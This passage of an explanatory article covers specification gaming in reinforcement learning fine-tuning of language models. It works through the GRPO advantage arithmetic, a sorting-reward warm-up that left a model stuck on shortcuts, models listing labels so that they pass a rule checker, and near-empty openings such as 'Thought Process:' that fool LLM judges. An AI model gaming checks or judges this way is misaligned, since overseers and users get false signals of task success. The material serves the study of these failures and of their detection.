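# Specification gaming in reinforcement learning fine-tuning: why models get stuck in shortcuts and whether a new reward or a curriculum recovers them

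## What is specification gaming, and how does reinforcement learning fine-tuning produce it?

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but not as its designer intended. It occurs mainly in reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a system makes many attempts at a task, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts towards the attempts that scored well. Developers now use these methods to fine-tune language models (to further train models that can already read and write) on mathematics, programming and other work that a computer program can mark. During this training, a model can find a way of answering that earns some reward without doing the task. In one 2025 experiment, a model that earned reward for sorting a list of activities began to submit the sorted list instead of the schedule the task required.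 Correcting the reward does not always stop this behaviour, because of how the training works.

### Early cases

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, report having collected around 60 examples of it. They attribute the problem to how the task is specified, because an algorithm that finds a loophole is working well as an algorithm. They use "specification" broadly, to cover the choice of training environment as well as the reward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it still scores highly on the evaluation function.

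The problem is much older than language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and reach a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

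Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a toy example. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, so a step forward now earns 2 points while a step back still loses 1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1 point per loop, and enough loops earn more than the 100 points for reaching the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this kind to bonuses that do not derive from a "potential", a value assigned to each position. Their remedy gives the agent a bonus equal to the new position's value minus the old one's. A step back then forfeits the 3 points that a step forward earned, so each loop loses 2 points, and the best behaviour under the altered reward is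 again the best behaviour under the original one.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the most famous case, a system trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, but none directly for progress around it. The system found a lagoon where it could turn the boat in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the system scored on average 20% more than human players.

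In both cases the reward was partial, meaning it was given for one step or aspect of the task on the way to the result. A full reward is given only when the final answer is correct. A shortcut is a simple behavior, such as a way of answering or of steering a boat, that earns a reward without solving the task.

### Training on answers that a program can check

In the older approach to fine-tuning language models, a second neural network, called the reward model, scores responses. Developers train it on people's preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on open language models, kept the objective but replaced the reward model with a function that verifies the response, and introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, lists typical checks, including unit tests for code (small programs that run the code and compare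 its output with the correct output) and exact matches with known answers in mathematics.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) uses the problem of counting the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117. In a single round of training on this problem, the training program gives it to the model as a prompt and samples several responses, called rollouts. These differ because the model picks each next word, or piece of a word, with some randomness. A checker extracts the final answer from each rollout and returns 1 if it is 117 and 0 if it is not. An update then changes the model's weights slightly to make the words of the better rollouts more probable, and the next round samples from the changed model. In this basic form, the model is never shown a worked solution and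 learns only from its own sampled responses.

Theory treats the model as a policy, which means that for each prompt it is a probability distribution over the responses it might give. Entropy measures how widely the distribution spreads. A policy that splits evenly between two ways of answering has an entropy of one bit; at 99 to 1 the figure is about 0.08. Training aims to maximise the expected reward, often minus a second term:

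expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence in this term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one from which training began. The penalty pulls the policy back towards that model, and β sets its strength. Many implementations set β to zero, as *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that a learned reward model is reliable only near the responses it was trained on, so the policy must not stray far, whereas a rule-based checker is equally reliable everywhere. This argument assumes that the rule captures the whole task, so the case for dropping the penalty is weaker when the reward is partial.

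Because rollouts vary, a model that fails a problem on one try may solve it on another. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.5%, this is about 4% with eight tries and 47% with 128. If training samples eight rollouts per prompt, such a problem would yield a correct answer roughly once in every 25 times it is used. Trainers can improve the odds with a curriculum, which is a planned choice or order of problems or rewards, usually from easier to harder.

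### The group advantage

How much should each rollout count in the update? *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method that now dominates, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. It compares rollouts only with others for the same prompt. In a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, rollout i receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

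The update raises the probability of every word in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every word in a rollout with a negative advantage. The larger the advantage in either direction, the stronger the push. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing the probabilities. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question and a β of 0.04.

Suppose a smaller group of eight has two correct rollouts (reward 1) and six wrong ones (reward 0), so the mean reward is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for each correct rollout and 0.0625 for each wrong one, which adds up to 1.5. Dividing by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does, gives a variance of 0.1875 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore gets 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The same calculation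 gives the following values for other groups of eight.

| Rollouts with reward 1 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of reward 1 | Advantage of reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

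A success gets the largest positive advantage when it is the only one in its group. In the first and last rows, all rewards in the group are equal, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update apart from any KL penalty. (The formula alone would give zero divided by zero, so programs add a tiny constant to the denominator.) According to *RePO* (2025), this happens when tasks are far too easy or far too hard, or when the policy's outputs have become less diverse during training.

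GRPO is derived from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which estimates the expected reward with an extra trained network, typically about as large as the model. RLOO, a similar method that *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists alongside GRPO for RLVR, compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, which still subtracts the group mean but removes the division by the standard deviation and an adjustment for response length, because both distort the objective.

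### How a shortcut earns its advantage

The formula uses only the rewards. Suppose the checker gives a reward of 1 for getting one step of a problem right, and two of eight rollouts contain only that step. The other six attempt the whole problem but get that step wrong. Each shortcut receives +1.73 and each full attempt −0.58, the same values as if the shortcuts had been correct solutions. The update makes the model slightly more likely to take the shortcut, so the next group will probably contain more shortcuts.

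Making the partial reward smaller does not necessarily weaken this effect. If the partial reward is 0.1 and no rollout in the group receives any other reward, the mean and standard deviation shrink by the same factor as the reward, so the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. (Under Dr. GRPO, the advantages would shrink to 0.075 and −0.025.) If the group also contains a complete solution, with one rollout at 1, two shortcuts at 0.1 and five failures at 0, the complete solution's advantage is about +2.6 and the shortcuts' advantages are slightly negative. Whether a small partial reward produces a shortcut therefore depends a good deal on how often the model solves the whole task while the partial reward is in force.

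Textbook accounts tend to treat this as a residual problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that RLVR avoids reward-model error and names one remaining failure mode, solutions that pass verification without being correct. When the check is incomplete, many such solutions can pass. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* calls two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected value of one while lowering that of the other. It proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that choose with probabilities, as language models do), two rewards that do not rank all policies identically can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Almost any partial reward therefore leaves room for gaming in principle, though the theorem does not establish whether training will find the policies that exploit it.

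Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues offer some evidence that reinforcement learning often increases specification gaming. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by unintended means, such as a programming problem with one faulty unit test that only a wrong program can pass. They then compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. The later model gamed more in every pair, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. Averaged over settings, the increase was 43% outside coding and 301% in coding. The comparison is imperfect because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to game them at all, and in one pair the later model had also gone through a different kind of preference training. The tests also measured finished models on new tasks, so they show a tendency that remains after training,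 but not when a shortcut takes over during it.

### Two kinds of stalled training

Flat accuracy during training can indicate either a zero-reward stall or a shortcut stall. In a zero-reward stall, no rollout earns any reward, so every group looks like the first row of the table and the model doesn't change. In a shortcut stall, some rollouts do earn reward, but the model learns a shortcut from it, and the shortcut eventually displaces correct attempts.

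Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, produced both on one task. They gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a description of a star-shaped graph and asked for the path from the centre to a named end point. When the graph had ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never found the path, even with up to 1,000 rounds of Dr. GRPO training. Three existing methods designed by other researchers for scarce rewards also left its success rate at zero.

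The same authors then mixed in an equal number of easy graphs with only two branches. Reward was now plentiful, but the average rose to about 0.5 and stopped, because the model had learned to solve only the easy half. Its written reasoning showed that it often explored two branches and then committed to an answer, which works on a graph with two branches but fails on one with ten. The checker was correct throughout. The shortcut came from the mix of problems, which counts as part of the specification in the broad sense that Krakovna and colleagues use. The sorting experiment produced the same type of result, though there the reward itself was incomplete.

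Whether a model stalls at zero reward depends on how likely it is to produce a rewarded output before training, and large models can stall too. Clay and colleagues trained several models to produce one exact sentence, rewarding only the whole sentence. A model that already produced it 3.5% of the time reached 99.9%, while one that started at 0.48% reached 10%. The largest of the unmodified models never produced the sentence in 10,000 samples before training, and training did not change that.

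The accuracy curve alone isn't enough to tell the two stalls apart. Rising reward with flat accuracy suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one. Clay and colleagues also took a model in which they had suppressed the right answer to the 117 problem and trained it with credit for intermediate steps. Its average reward climbed to around 0.6 while its correct answers stayed at zero, and they interpret this as genuine relearning of the steps. After the trainer replaces a partial reward with the full one, the reward curve no longer helps, because a model that always takes the shortcut earns zero in every group, as does a model that never had a chance of solving the problem. At that point it makes sense to read the rollouts and compare pass@k before and after training. If the starting model solved some problems in many tries and the trained model solves none, the model has lost some of its ability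 to solve them during training.

The two kinds of stall need to be distinguished because a remedy for one can worsen the other. A model that has never earned a reward needs a first success, and a partial reward is an obvious way to provide a signal until then. On the 117 problem, Clay and colleagues raised a model's success rate from 3.9% to only 10.2% with the full reward, but to 92.2% when a second language model gave credit for five intermediate steps. This was a single problem with a reward tailored to it, and the starting rate was low but not zero. When a model has learned a shortcut, the partial reward may be what sustains it, and adding more would then entrench it. The KL penalty also acts differently in the two cases. It pulls a model with a learned shortcut back towards its starting point even when all rewards are equal, but it does nothing for a model that has not moved. Restarting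 from the original model discards a shortcut but does not help with a zero-reward stall, because the original model is the one that fails to earn a reward.

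## What happened when a model was rewarded only for sorting?

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained a language model on two puzzles to find out whether reinforcement learning improves its reasoning or only its scores. In most runs they rewarded the final answer, but in a few additional runs they rewarded only sorting a list, the first step in solving one of the puzzles. The model began to give the sorted list as its answer, and its accuracy fell to nearly 0%. They also tried the sorting reward as a warm-up, training the model on it first and then switching to a reward for correct answers. The model recovered after a warm-up of 10 updates. Recovery was much harder after 20 updates, and after 30 the model did not improve at all.

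### The two puzzles

In the first puzzle, activity scheduling, the model receives a table of activities with start and end times. It must choose as many activities as possible without any overlapping, though one may start the minute another ends. Its response must end with two lines. The first lists the IDs of the chosen activities in order of end time, and the second gives their count.

A simple method always finds a best schedule. Sort the activities by end time, go down the list, and take each one that starts no earlier than the last chosen activity ended. This works because the activity that ends first leaves the most time for the others, so any best schedule can swap its first activity for that one at no cost. The prompt included this method as a hint. Here it is applied to the five activities in the paper's sample prompt:

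| Activity, in order of end time | Time | Decision | Largest schedule so far | Number of schedules of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 04:48–06:14 | take | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 06:09–07:24 | skip (overlaps 5) | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 07:13–08:23 | take | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 07:29–09:28 | skip (overlaps 2) | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 08:24–10:18 | take | 3 | 1 |

The sorted list is 5, 1, 2, 3, 4. The correct schedule is 5, 2, 4, so the correct count is 3.

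Alam and Rastogi kept only problems with exactly one best schedule, so the checker can compare a response with one stored answer without marking an equally good alternative wrong. The last two columns show how their program counts the best schedules. At each activity, it compares the best schedule that includes the activity with the best one that leaves it out, and adds the two counts if they tie. At activity 3, for example, the program can combine 3 with either 5 or 1, or leave 3 out and keep 5 and 2, so three schedules tie at two activities. Activity 4 then extends only the pair 5 and 2 to a schedule of three. Each problem had 5 to 16 activities, which started within a nine-hour period and lasted from 10 minutes to two hours.

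The second puzzle is the longest increasing subsequence. The model sees a column of 5 to 16 whole numbers and must pick as many as possible, in their original order, so that each is larger than the one picked before it. In the sample prompt, the answer is rows 3, 4 and 5, which hold 335, 452 and 606. The standard method compares each number with every earlier one to find the longest increasing selection that ends with it, which takes 120 comparisons for 16 numbers. These problems also had unique solutions. Sorting by end time has no counterpart in this puzzle, so the sorting experiments used only the scheduling task.

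### Five ways of rewarding a response

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with about seven billion parameters. Each update used 2,048 responses, eight for each of 256 prompts, and a standard run had 120 updates. The runs used no KL penalty.

The rewards differed in which part of the response the checker compared with the stored solution. Write a for the count in the response and s for its list of IDs, with a* and s* for the correct ones. Suppose that the model responds to the sample prompt with the sorted list 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 and a count of 5. It would score as follows:

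| Reward | Formula | Score of the sorted list |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 if a = a*, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Answer and format | answer reward plus credit for the required format | 0 for the answer part |
| Exact sequence | 1 if s = s*, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Prefix | matching entries at the start of s and s* ÷ length of s*, less a deduction | 1/3 − 0.1 ≈ 0.23 |
| Sorting | match with all the activities in order of end time; 1 if perfect | 1 |

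The prefix score is above zero because the sorted list and the correct schedule both begin with activity 5. They differ from the second entry on, so one of three entries matches, and a deduction of 0.1 applies. The prefix reward therefore also gives partial credit, but a model can raise its score further only by getting more of the schedule right. The sorting reward is already at its maximum, so finding the correct schedule would not increase it.

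The answer reward also has a weakness, because it checks only one small number, which a model can get right without producing a valid schedule. Alam and Rastogi therefore report two accuracies throughout, one for the count and one for the list of IDs.

### What the model learned from the ordinary rewards

Models trained on the sequence rewards scheduled well, but they produced an exactly sorted list only about 2% of the time, even though sorting is the first step of the method in the prompt. Removing the hint from the test prompts did not significantly change accuracy, which suggests that the models did not rely on it.

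The 2% figure counts only sorted lists that the models wrote out, so a model that sorted without writing out the result would fail. The researchers looked for paragraphs containing "sort", "sorted" or "sorting", cut them off at words such as "select" or "therefore", and extracted the ID numbers. A list passed only if it contained every activity once and in the right order, and a response with no such list failed. The researchers also used a more lenient measure, the longest unbroken stretch of a list that matches the true order. A model can also sort incorrectly and still reach the right schedule. If it wrote 5, 2, 1, 3, 4 for the sample problem and then applied the rule, it would still choose 5, 2 and 4. So the models were not visibly using the textbook method, but the 2% figure doesn't show what they did instead.

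On the subsequence puzzle, the model trained on the answer reward soon dropped most of its written reasoning. Its entropy also fell sharply, meaning its responses became less varied. With the format reward added, responses stayed about as long as the starting model's and entropy stayed higher. Both versions ended with similar accuracy, so the extra text seems to have contributed little. Nearly all of the format-trained model's responses contained Python code, compared with 35.1% of the starting model's, but the model did not work through the code step by step to reach its answer.

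Alam and Rastogi then asked whether simple properties of the numbers could predict the length a model would give. They fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to properties such as the longest unbroken rise, the number of record highs (numbers larger than everything before them) and the results of several quick approximate searches. They tested it on problems that were not used to fit it. R² is the share of the variation in the model's answers that the forest accounted for, and the error is the average distance between the predicted answer and the model's answer.

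| Training reward | R² | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | −0.002 | 2.745 |
| Answer | 0.741 | 0.269 |
| Exact sequence | 0.781 | 0.289 |
| Prefix | 0.841 | 0.227 |
| Answer and format | 0.867 | 0.209 |

They read this as a sign that training amplified heuristics, or rules of thumb that track the task's structure. The table is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because several of the properties are themselves good approximations of the correct length, so the answers of a model that solved every problem properly would probably also be quite predictable from them. The table does show that the trained models' answers depended systematically on the input, whereas the starting model's answers were almost unrelated to these properties. The shortened responses are better evidence of a rule of thumb, since 120 comparisons are a lot to do in a few words, although a model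 can do some computation without writing it down.

A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, was more accurate than Qwen on both puzzles, and its results changed in much the same way after training.

### Rewarding the sorting step

The models scheduled well but sorted badly, so a reward for sorting seemed worth trying. When Alam and Rastogi trained the model on the sorting reward alone, both accuracies fell to nearly 0%. The model was giving the sorted sequence and ignoring the rule against overlaps.

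A sorted list of all the activities is a correct schedule only if none of them overlap. The chance of no overlaps is about 6% for five activities drawn at random from the paper's ranges, and about 1% for six. Discarding problems with several best schedules raises these chances, because a problem without overlaps always has a unique solution. But most problems had more than six activities, which makes overlaps more likely. We would therefore expect a model that always outputs the whole list to have an accuracy close to zero.

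The researchers next combined the answer, sequence and sorting rewards with equal weights, which brought accuracy back to the level of the sequence reward alone. With the exact-sequence version, a list that is only sorted earns one third of the total reward, while a correct schedule earns at least two thirds, for the count and the sequence. The model was therefore still rewarded for the shortcut, but it earned more whenever it found a correct schedule.

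The combination did not improve sorting on the test problems, and the researchers concluded that sorting in isolation brings no complementary benefit. That conclusion may be too broad. If the sorting reward applied to the same line of IDs as the sequence reward, the two rewards conflicted, because a line that contains only the chosen activities cannot also contain all of them. A model would then earn the most reward by giving up the sorting credit, and the result would be weak evidence about whether better sorting helps with scheduling. A fairer test would reward a sorted list in the reasoning and then separately reward the schedule.

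The mixed reward also worked only because the model found correct schedules often enough. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show that rewarding partly correct outputs can harm training if the starting model is noticeably more likely to produce them than fully correct ones. They also prove, for a simplified kind of policy with a single prompt, that outputs with middling reward can gain probability and delay progress for an arbitrarily long time. The sorted list is such an output under the mixed scheduling reward. If this result carries over, the same mixture could have failed on longer problems, or with a weaker model that seldom found a correct schedule.

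### Switching from the sorting reward to the answer reward

The warm-up experiments used the sorting reward first, then the answer reward for the rest of the run. They differed only in the length of the first phase.

| Updates on the sorting reward | Responses sampled in that phase | After the switch to the answer reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,480 | the model recovered |
| 20 | 40,960 | recovery was severely hindered |
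| 30 | 61,440 | no improvement, even on the training problems |

The last row is the most informative. The model did not improve even on the problems for which it was receiving rewards, so the training itself had stopped working, rather than just failing to generalize to new problems. This probably happened because the model had almost stopped producing anything but sorted lists. It does not seem to have run out of time, either. If these runs had the standard length of 120 updates, 90 came after the switch, three times as many as in the warm-up.

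This failure is more striking because the answer reward ignores the list of IDs. On the sample problem, the model could have kept its wrong list of five activities and still earned the full reward by writing 3 as the count. It could also have given a common count such as 4 for every problem and been right some of the time. Since it made no progress, it must have been giving the wrong count almost every time. The recovery after 10 updates may not mean that the model learned to schedule, because the answer reward can improve its counts without teaching it to do so. The rewards for the sequence would have tested recovery more strictly.

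The three runs suggest that the length of the warm-up matters a great deal. The model that recovered and the one that struggled differed by ten warm-up updates, in a run of perhaps 120. The runs do not set a general limit of 10 or 20 updates, because how far a model moves in one update depends on the learning rate, the number of responses and how quickly the shortcut starts to earn reward. A partial reward followed by the full one has also worked as a warm-up on programming puzzles.

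### Gaming, or a reward that never asked for the task?

One could object that this was not gaming. The reward scored only sorting, not overlaps or the number of activities, so the model exploited no loophole when it learned to submit sorted lists.

The classic cases of specification gaming are a little different because the designers expected the reward to measure success. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Alam and Rastogi knew that sorting was only one step in making a schedule, and they wanted to find out whether rewarding it would help with the rest.

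Still, the behaviour fits the definition of specification gaming, and the prompt continued to ask for the largest set of activities without overlaps. A user who asked for a schedule and received clashing appointments would not care whether the reward had a loophole or a missing requirement. A reward that leaves out most of the task is also an extreme case of the misspecification that Krakovna and colleagues blame for gaming in general. The objection is more useful for choosing a remedy. A designer can tighten a check that has a loophole, but tightening the sorting reward would not have helped, because it already measured sorting correctly. It needed the rest of the task added, as in the mixed reward.

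This also explains why the guarantee for potential-based bonuses does not apply here. The guarantee covers bonuses added to the true reward. During the warm-up, the sorting reward replaced the true reward, so training did not reward the model for keeping abilities that the sorting reward left out.

After the switch, "gaming" no longer describes the model's behavior, because a sorted list now fails both the reward as written and the intended task, except on the few problems without overlaps. Gaming explains how the model came to output sorted lists, but its continuing to do so needs a separate explanation.

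In a later experiment, *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on problems that gave it a function's code and an output and asked for two different inputs that would produce that output. After training, the model solved about 90% of problems of the kind it had trained on, with functions it had not seen before, usually by working backwards through the function, which is the efficient method. On harder problems it often listed possible inputs one after another, and most failures came from lists that ran on until the response hit its length limit. Its use of the efficient method fell from 85% of responses to below 50% on the three harder test sets, and its accuracy on the hardest set was 6%.

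Pang and Wang argue that this is not reward hacking, because the model had earned its rewards with the intended method. That seems right, and it distinguishes their case from the sorting run, where the unwanted behaviour itself earned the reward. The models that Alam and Rastogi trained on the sequence rewards are harder to classify. They often produced correct schedules, so they satisfied both the prompt and the reward. Whether they took a shortcut depends on whether the researcher wanted correct schedules or a particular way of finding them.

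### How much the sorting runs can support

Alam and Rastogi describe the sorting experiments, which cover one model on one task, in a single paragraph with one figure. The figure has one curve for each length of warm-up, and they mention no repeats of these runs with different random seeds. The outcomes after 10 and 30 updates differ so much that chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the 20-update run, which fell between them, could easily come out differently in a second attempt. The curves show accuracy only on the training problems, so they establish that training stalled but not how well the recovered model would have done on new problems.

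More importantly for the explanation, they don't report how rare correct answers had become at the switch. With 2,048 responses per update, a model that was right once in a thousand responses would have produced about two correct ones per update. If training stalled despite those successes, it would need a different explanation than if there were none. Sampling a few hundred responses per problem from the model at 10, 20 and 30 updates would settle this, and the researchers sampled up to 256 per problem elsewhere in the paper.

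As of December 2026, the sorting runs appear to have no published replication. The closest parallel is *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026), which trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with a reward for correct answers to questions about videos. During training, Xu tested whether the model's answers changed when a video's frames were shuffled. An unchanged answer suggests that the model was not using the order of events. At first, about 75% to 78% of answers stayed the same. Between about steps 16 and 24, the share rose to around 91%, and a second run with another seed followed nearly the same curve.

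Xu then took saved versions of the model from before, during and after this rise and trained each for 50 more steps, penalizing correct answers that did not change when the frames were shuffled. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% when this training started before the rise, fell to between 74% and 78% when it started during the rise, and stayed between 78% and 88% when it started afterwards. As in the sorting runs, the correction worked much better when it came early.

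The parallel has limits, though. In another run, Xu applied the penalty from the first step. The shortcut still formed, and its share peaked at 89% before falling to 67% later in training. So a correction can sometimes undo a shortcut after it has formed, and 50 steps may have been too few for the model that received the penalty late. The penalty also acts directly on the quantity that the test measures. With the weight used here, a correct answer that survives shuffling earns 0, while a wrong answer in the proper format earns 0.1, so the reward favors changing answers whether or not the model watches the video more closely. Most importantly, the video model kept receiving different rewards for different answers after the correction, whereas the scheduling model may have received almost nothing but zeros, which makes recovery harder. Both changes came at around 20 steps, but this is probably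 a coincidence, given how much the tasks and the training differ.

*From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper only for the general point that this kind of training often makes correct answers more frequent without greatly extending what a model can solve. Its own method is still relevant to the sorting reward because it also gives credit for intermediate steps. A separate language model turns a worked solution into a series of smaller questions, ending with the original problem. The model being trained answers all of them in one response, and each answer receives its own advantage. Half of the rollouts use the original prompt with the ordinary reward. Compared with GRPO, this method raised average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks by 4.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter model.

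In the scheduling task, sorting would be the first question and the schedule the last. A model could then earn credit for the sorted list and still be rewarded for the schedule. But Jiang and colleagues give no credit for anything after the first wrong answer. The sequence-trained models scheduled well but almost never wrote out a correct sort, so in rollouts that use the series of questions, most of their correct schedules would earn no credit. Those schedules would be rewarded only in rollouts on the original prompt.

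## What other shortcuts have language models learned from incomplete rewards?

Alam and Rastogi deliberately left most of the scheduling task out of their sorting reward. Other rewards cover much more of the task, and their gaps are easier to overlook. Since 2024, researchers have reported shortcuts under checks that didn't test the rule behind an answer, judges that accepted responses containing no answer, and scoring systems that rewarded every step of a solution, even unnecessary ones.

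### Lists in place of rules

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used puzzles that describe some trains and their cars and label each train eastbound or westbound. The model must state a short logical rule that fits all the labels, for example that a train is eastbound if one of its cars is red. The usual check applies the rule to the given trains and compares the results with the labels. A response that just lists the eastbound trains passes this check, although it is useless for any new train.

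To catch such lists, the researchers checked every response on both the original puzzle and a copy with new names for all the trains and cars but the same colours and other properties. Only a real rule works on both, because a list of names fails on the copy. Some lists were harder to spot by eye because they had the form of a rule. In one, GPT-5 defined an eastbound train as one that has this car, or that car, and so on, naming each car.

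Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles, 250 of them in the hardest group. The last column below adds the real rules and the shortcuts together, which gives the score each model would have received from the usual check alone.

| Model | Shortcuts, all 1,000 puzzles | Real rules, hardest 250 | Shortcuts, hardest 250 | Score on the usual check, hardest 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
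| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% | 18 | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 13 | 2% | 7 | 5% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0 | 2% | 0 | 2% |

On the hardest puzzles, the usual check would have ranked GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models, well above GPT-5 itself.

Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral 3 models never used it. This comparison is limited because the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and because two of the three OLMo models produced no shortcuts despite going through RLVR. The Ministral models also wrote a syntactically valid rule only about half the time, so they had fewer chances to pass by any means. Comparing OLMo 3 with OLMo 3.1 is more informative,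 since version 3.1 had more of the same training. Version 3 produced no shortcuts, while version 3.1 produced them on 13 puzzles, though that was only 1.3% of the total.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles twice, for about 500 steps each time, once with the usual check as the reward and once with the renamed copy. In the first run, the model's scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. Then the score on the usual check kept climbing while the other levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

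*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical analysis that mentions the label lists as an example, treats a rise in reward alongside a fall in correctness as the characteristic sign of reward hacking. By that standard, the OLMo run is a milder case than the sorting run, because the score for real rules stopped improving but did not collapse. The model seems to have learned to write lists mainly for puzzles it could not solve.

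Renaming also closes only one loophole. A response could describe every eastbound train by its full set of properties and join the descriptions with "or". This rule would pass both checks because it names no train, but it would still miss the pattern. Catching it would require a limit on the length of the rule or a test on new trains.

### Judges that accept an opening line

Exact matching works poorly for open-ended questions because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Some developers therefore use a second language model as a judge. It receives the question, the response and a reference answer, and replies yes or no. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge.

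The problem first showed in the length of the responses, which fell below 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) while the KL divergence from the starting model surged. The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 other questions. It replied only "Thought Process:" to 94.26% of them, and most of the rest got a similar opening, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct. A light KL penalty (β = 0.01), which pulls the model towards the starting model, did not prevent this.

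If an opening line passes 90% of the time, the model earns more reward on average by using it than by honestly trying to answer any question it gets right less than 90% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues next tested how widely judges make this mistake. They submitted ten nearly empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages, as answers to questions from five collections. On average, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 66.8% of them and LLaMA3-70B-Instruct 80.6%. Leading commercial models of the time accepted fewer on average, with rates of 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 6.0% for o1, but the rates were much higher for some combinations of response and collection. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the questions in MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

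The researchers suspect that large judges accept a blank space because they solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. As a partial test, the researchers removed the question from the judge's prompt. The 72-billion-parameter judge's error rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On open-ended reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation seems to fit mathematics better than other subjects.

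Fine-tuning a model as a judge does not necessarily make it harder to exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a run in which a model learned to exploit a fine-tuned judge, while a judge without fine-tuning and a rule-based checker showed no such instability. The researchers detected this by having GPT-4o also grade each saved version's responses to 1,000 training questions. A growing gap between the two grades meant that the model was exploiting the judge. This check is sensible, but GPT-4o can be fooled too. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it accepted one stock opening as an answer to 53.6% of arithmetic questions. If a model in training found a phrase that fooled both judges, the gap would stay small.

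### Steps that earn credit by themselves

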